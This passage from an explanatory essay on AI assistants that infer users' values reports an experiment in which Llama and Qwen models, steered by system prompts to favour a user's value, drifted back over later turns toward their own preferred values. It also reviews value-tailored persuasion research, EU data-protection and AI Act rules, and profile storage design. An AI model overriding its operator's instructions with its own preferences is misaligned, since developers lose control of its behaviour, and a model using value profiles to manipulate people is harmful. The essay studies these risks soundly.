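Two of the four steering methods used written instructions. One was a system prompt, a standing instruction given before the conversation. The other added reminders when a separate model classified the assistant as drifting. The other two methods changed the assistant's internal numbers directly, one by a fixed strength and one by a strength that depended on the assistant's current state. After each reply, a probe estimated how strongly the assistant's internal state expressed each value.

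Without steering, the assistants leaned towards universalism and self-direction. When only the user pressed for a value, they tended to go along with it. When the user and the researchers' steering promoted opposing values, the one the model already favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons, regardless of who promoted it.

In the case closest to the receptionist's, a user holds a value and the assistant has a system prompt to support it. The table shows the results for values the model favoured less. Each number is the difference between two standardised probe scores, and a positive number means that the assistant moved back towards its usual preference between the first and tenth replies.

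| Assistant | Value promoted | Drift with user pressure alone | Drift with user pressure and a system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | Power | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Power | 0.18 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Power | −0.24 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-14B | Security | −1.18 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Security | 0.09 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Security | 0.03 | 0.89 |

With the system prompt, both Llama models drifted back much further. Llama 8B moved towards power for the first three or four turns, but by turn 7 it was expressing universalism more strongly, even though the prompt and the user both still favoured power.

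Testing only one reply would not reveal this. In another condition, Qwen was prompted to favour self-direction while the user pressed for security. Self-direction led by 2.10 in the first reply, but by only 0.1 to 0.4 in later replies.

Reminders kept Llama 8B favouring power, but in the scenarios about security they did no better than a plain system prompt. Changing the model's internal numbers led to less reversion but sometimes ruined the text. When the fixed-strength method steered Llama 8B towards security and the user also pressed for security, the model fell into repetitive loops. Its coherence score was 28.5 out of 100, compared with 93.0 under user pressure alone.

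The models are smaller than today's best, and real users may push less consistently than Gemma did. The probe is also imperfect. Its scores had a rank correlation of about .66 with the value labels in existing datasets, and the researchers didn't check it against human judgements of the conversations. Still, a developer who writes "this user puts security first" into a prompt shouldn't assume that the instruction will keep working. Keeping the receptionist's weights in a separate statistical model wouldn't solve this, because the language model would still write the advice.

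### Persuasion fitted to someone's values

Someone who wanted the receptionist's money or vote could use the same estimate to choose arguments that appeal to her. One version of this, which psychologists call moral reframing, is to argue for a position using values the audience already holds.

Kaplan, Vaccaro and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested moral reframing on 597 American conservatives. Loyalty messages, about protecting the community and America, reduced anti-mask beliefs compared with messages on unrelated subjects. Because the comparison messages were unrelated to masks, an ordinary message in favour of masks might have worked just as well.

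A stricter test is whether the same message affects people differently depending on their values. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* ran this test with the two main candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. In its second study, the predicted interaction was not significant for two outcomes and marginally significant for the third.

Attitudes can also change without any change in behaviour. In *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, messages about care and fairness raised people's intention to vote for a pro-refugee candidate but didn't change their concern about refugee numbers, their views on refugee policy or their behaviour towards refugees.

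These mixed results fit a wider pattern. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices about how to write a message, such as whether to tell a story. The typical average effect was a correlation of about .10. At that size, someone who reads the better version has about a 56% chance of being more persuaded than someone who reads the other. The version that is better on average could still do worse in a particular case. The review covers message design in general, so it is only indirect evidence about matching values.

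Evidence about language models is thinner. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised its messages. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) calls the evidence on fine-grained targeting mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites work in which messages tailored to people's personalities or values beat generic ones. It also cites a study in which GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, and large studies in which targeting added little to a strong generic prompt.

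Errors in the value profile would weaken targeting further. If a matched message gains as much as a mismatched one loses, a persuader whose profile picks the right message 60% of the time would get only 20% of the benefit of a perfect profile (60% minus 40%).

That is less reassuring for a population than for one person, because an extra effect of one percentage point would change 100,000 decisions among ten million people. The Hong Kong experiment also showed that a chatbot can be persuasive without a value profile.

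### What EU law covers

If the receptionist lives in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company can do with its estimate of her values. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. One exception is the person's explicit consent, according to Practical Privacy's *Special category edition*.

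The rule also covers inferences. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes a case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 9 applies to data that reveal such information indirectly. In that case, readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from the name of their partner, which had been published online.

In a case about Meta, the CJEU applied Article 9 to a social network that linked people's accounts with their visits to other websites and apps. Such processing counts as sensitive if it can reveal protected information about the user or anyone else. By the same reasoning, a note that the receptionist's friend is waiting for a test result could be health data about the friend, who may never have used the assistant.

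How much a person weighs friends against rules probably doesn't reveal a protected belief by itself. But a high weight on tradition could suggest that the person is religious, and a full value profile could suggest their politics. It is less clear how strong such a link has to be to count as revealing a belief. A developer would be wise to treat a full profile as sensitive.

Under the GDPR, as reproduced in a CJEU document in *Schrems v Meta* (2024), consent must also be as easy to withdraw as to give. Anyone judging whether consent was free must consider whether the company made its service depend on data it didn't need. If the assistant can answer the receptionist without storing her profile, the company will struggle to justify making her accept one.

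These rules may change. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* analyses amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. One would let sensitive data stay in AI datasets, systems or models in certain circumstances if removing it took "disproportionate effort". Another would link the use of personal data for developing and operating AI to "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. The Commission dropped a draft change to the treatment of sensitive data itself (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

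The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced on 21 October that it had agreed its position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, this position adds safeguards to the exception for sensitive data in AI. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that AI companies' interests would generally override people's rights, and that the rights the Council's text mentions as safeguards would apply anyway.

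The amendments are not yet law, and Parliament was still discussing them in November 2026, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. They could also let employers resist a worker's request for her own data if she wants it for another purpose, such as an employment dispute. That would matter to the receptionist if the hospital provided her assistant and used its profile of her to decide whom to trust with patients' records.

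Article 5 of the EU's AI Act separately bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The amendments in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announcement keep the law's main provisions.

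Article 5 doesn't ban every message fitted to someone's values. A chatbot that hides its aim while arguing for a stricter moral judgement may well be deceptive, but a small change in a rating would hardly count as significant harm. A chatbot that used the receptionist's loyalty to talk her into a ruinous loan for a friend would come much closer to what the article bans.

The amended Act, which took effect in July 2026 according to European Law Blog, also gives developers more freedom to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may need this data to check whether value profiles are less accurate for some groups than for others.

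### Storing a profile or starting afresh

A person who can't see their profile can make little use of a right to correct it. When OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, users could read and delete its "saved memories". They could also stop it from drawing on past conversations, but they had no complete list of the information it had taken from those conversations. An assistant with that design could act on a guess about the receptionist's loyalty that she couldn't find and correct.

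An explicit profile would let the user see the assistant's guess about her values. She could correct it and wouldn't have to answer the same questions every week, and an auditor could check whether it affected the assistant's advice. But she might edit it to look better or accept a well-written description that doesn't fit her. Her employer or an advertiser might get hold of it, and it would go out of date as her priorities changed.

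Keeping no profile avoids most of these risks, but the assistant then has to ask a few questions in each conversation. It still won't be neutral, because it will form impressions as the conversation goes on, and where it has none it may fall back on the model's usual preferences, as the models in *Model vs. User* often did.

An assistant that answers a single question about a test result has little reason to keep anything afterwards. One that handles the receptionist's messages and shifts every week has more reason to keep an explicit profile, if she agrees to it. The profile should mostly contain things she has said, with the date and setting, such as "In March, when discussing work, she said she would give up a paid shift to take a friend to hospital." She can easily tell whether that is still true, but would find it much harder to check a loyalty score of 0.7. The assistant can recalculate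 the weights from these statements when it needs them, and if she deletes a statement, it should stop affecting the estimate.
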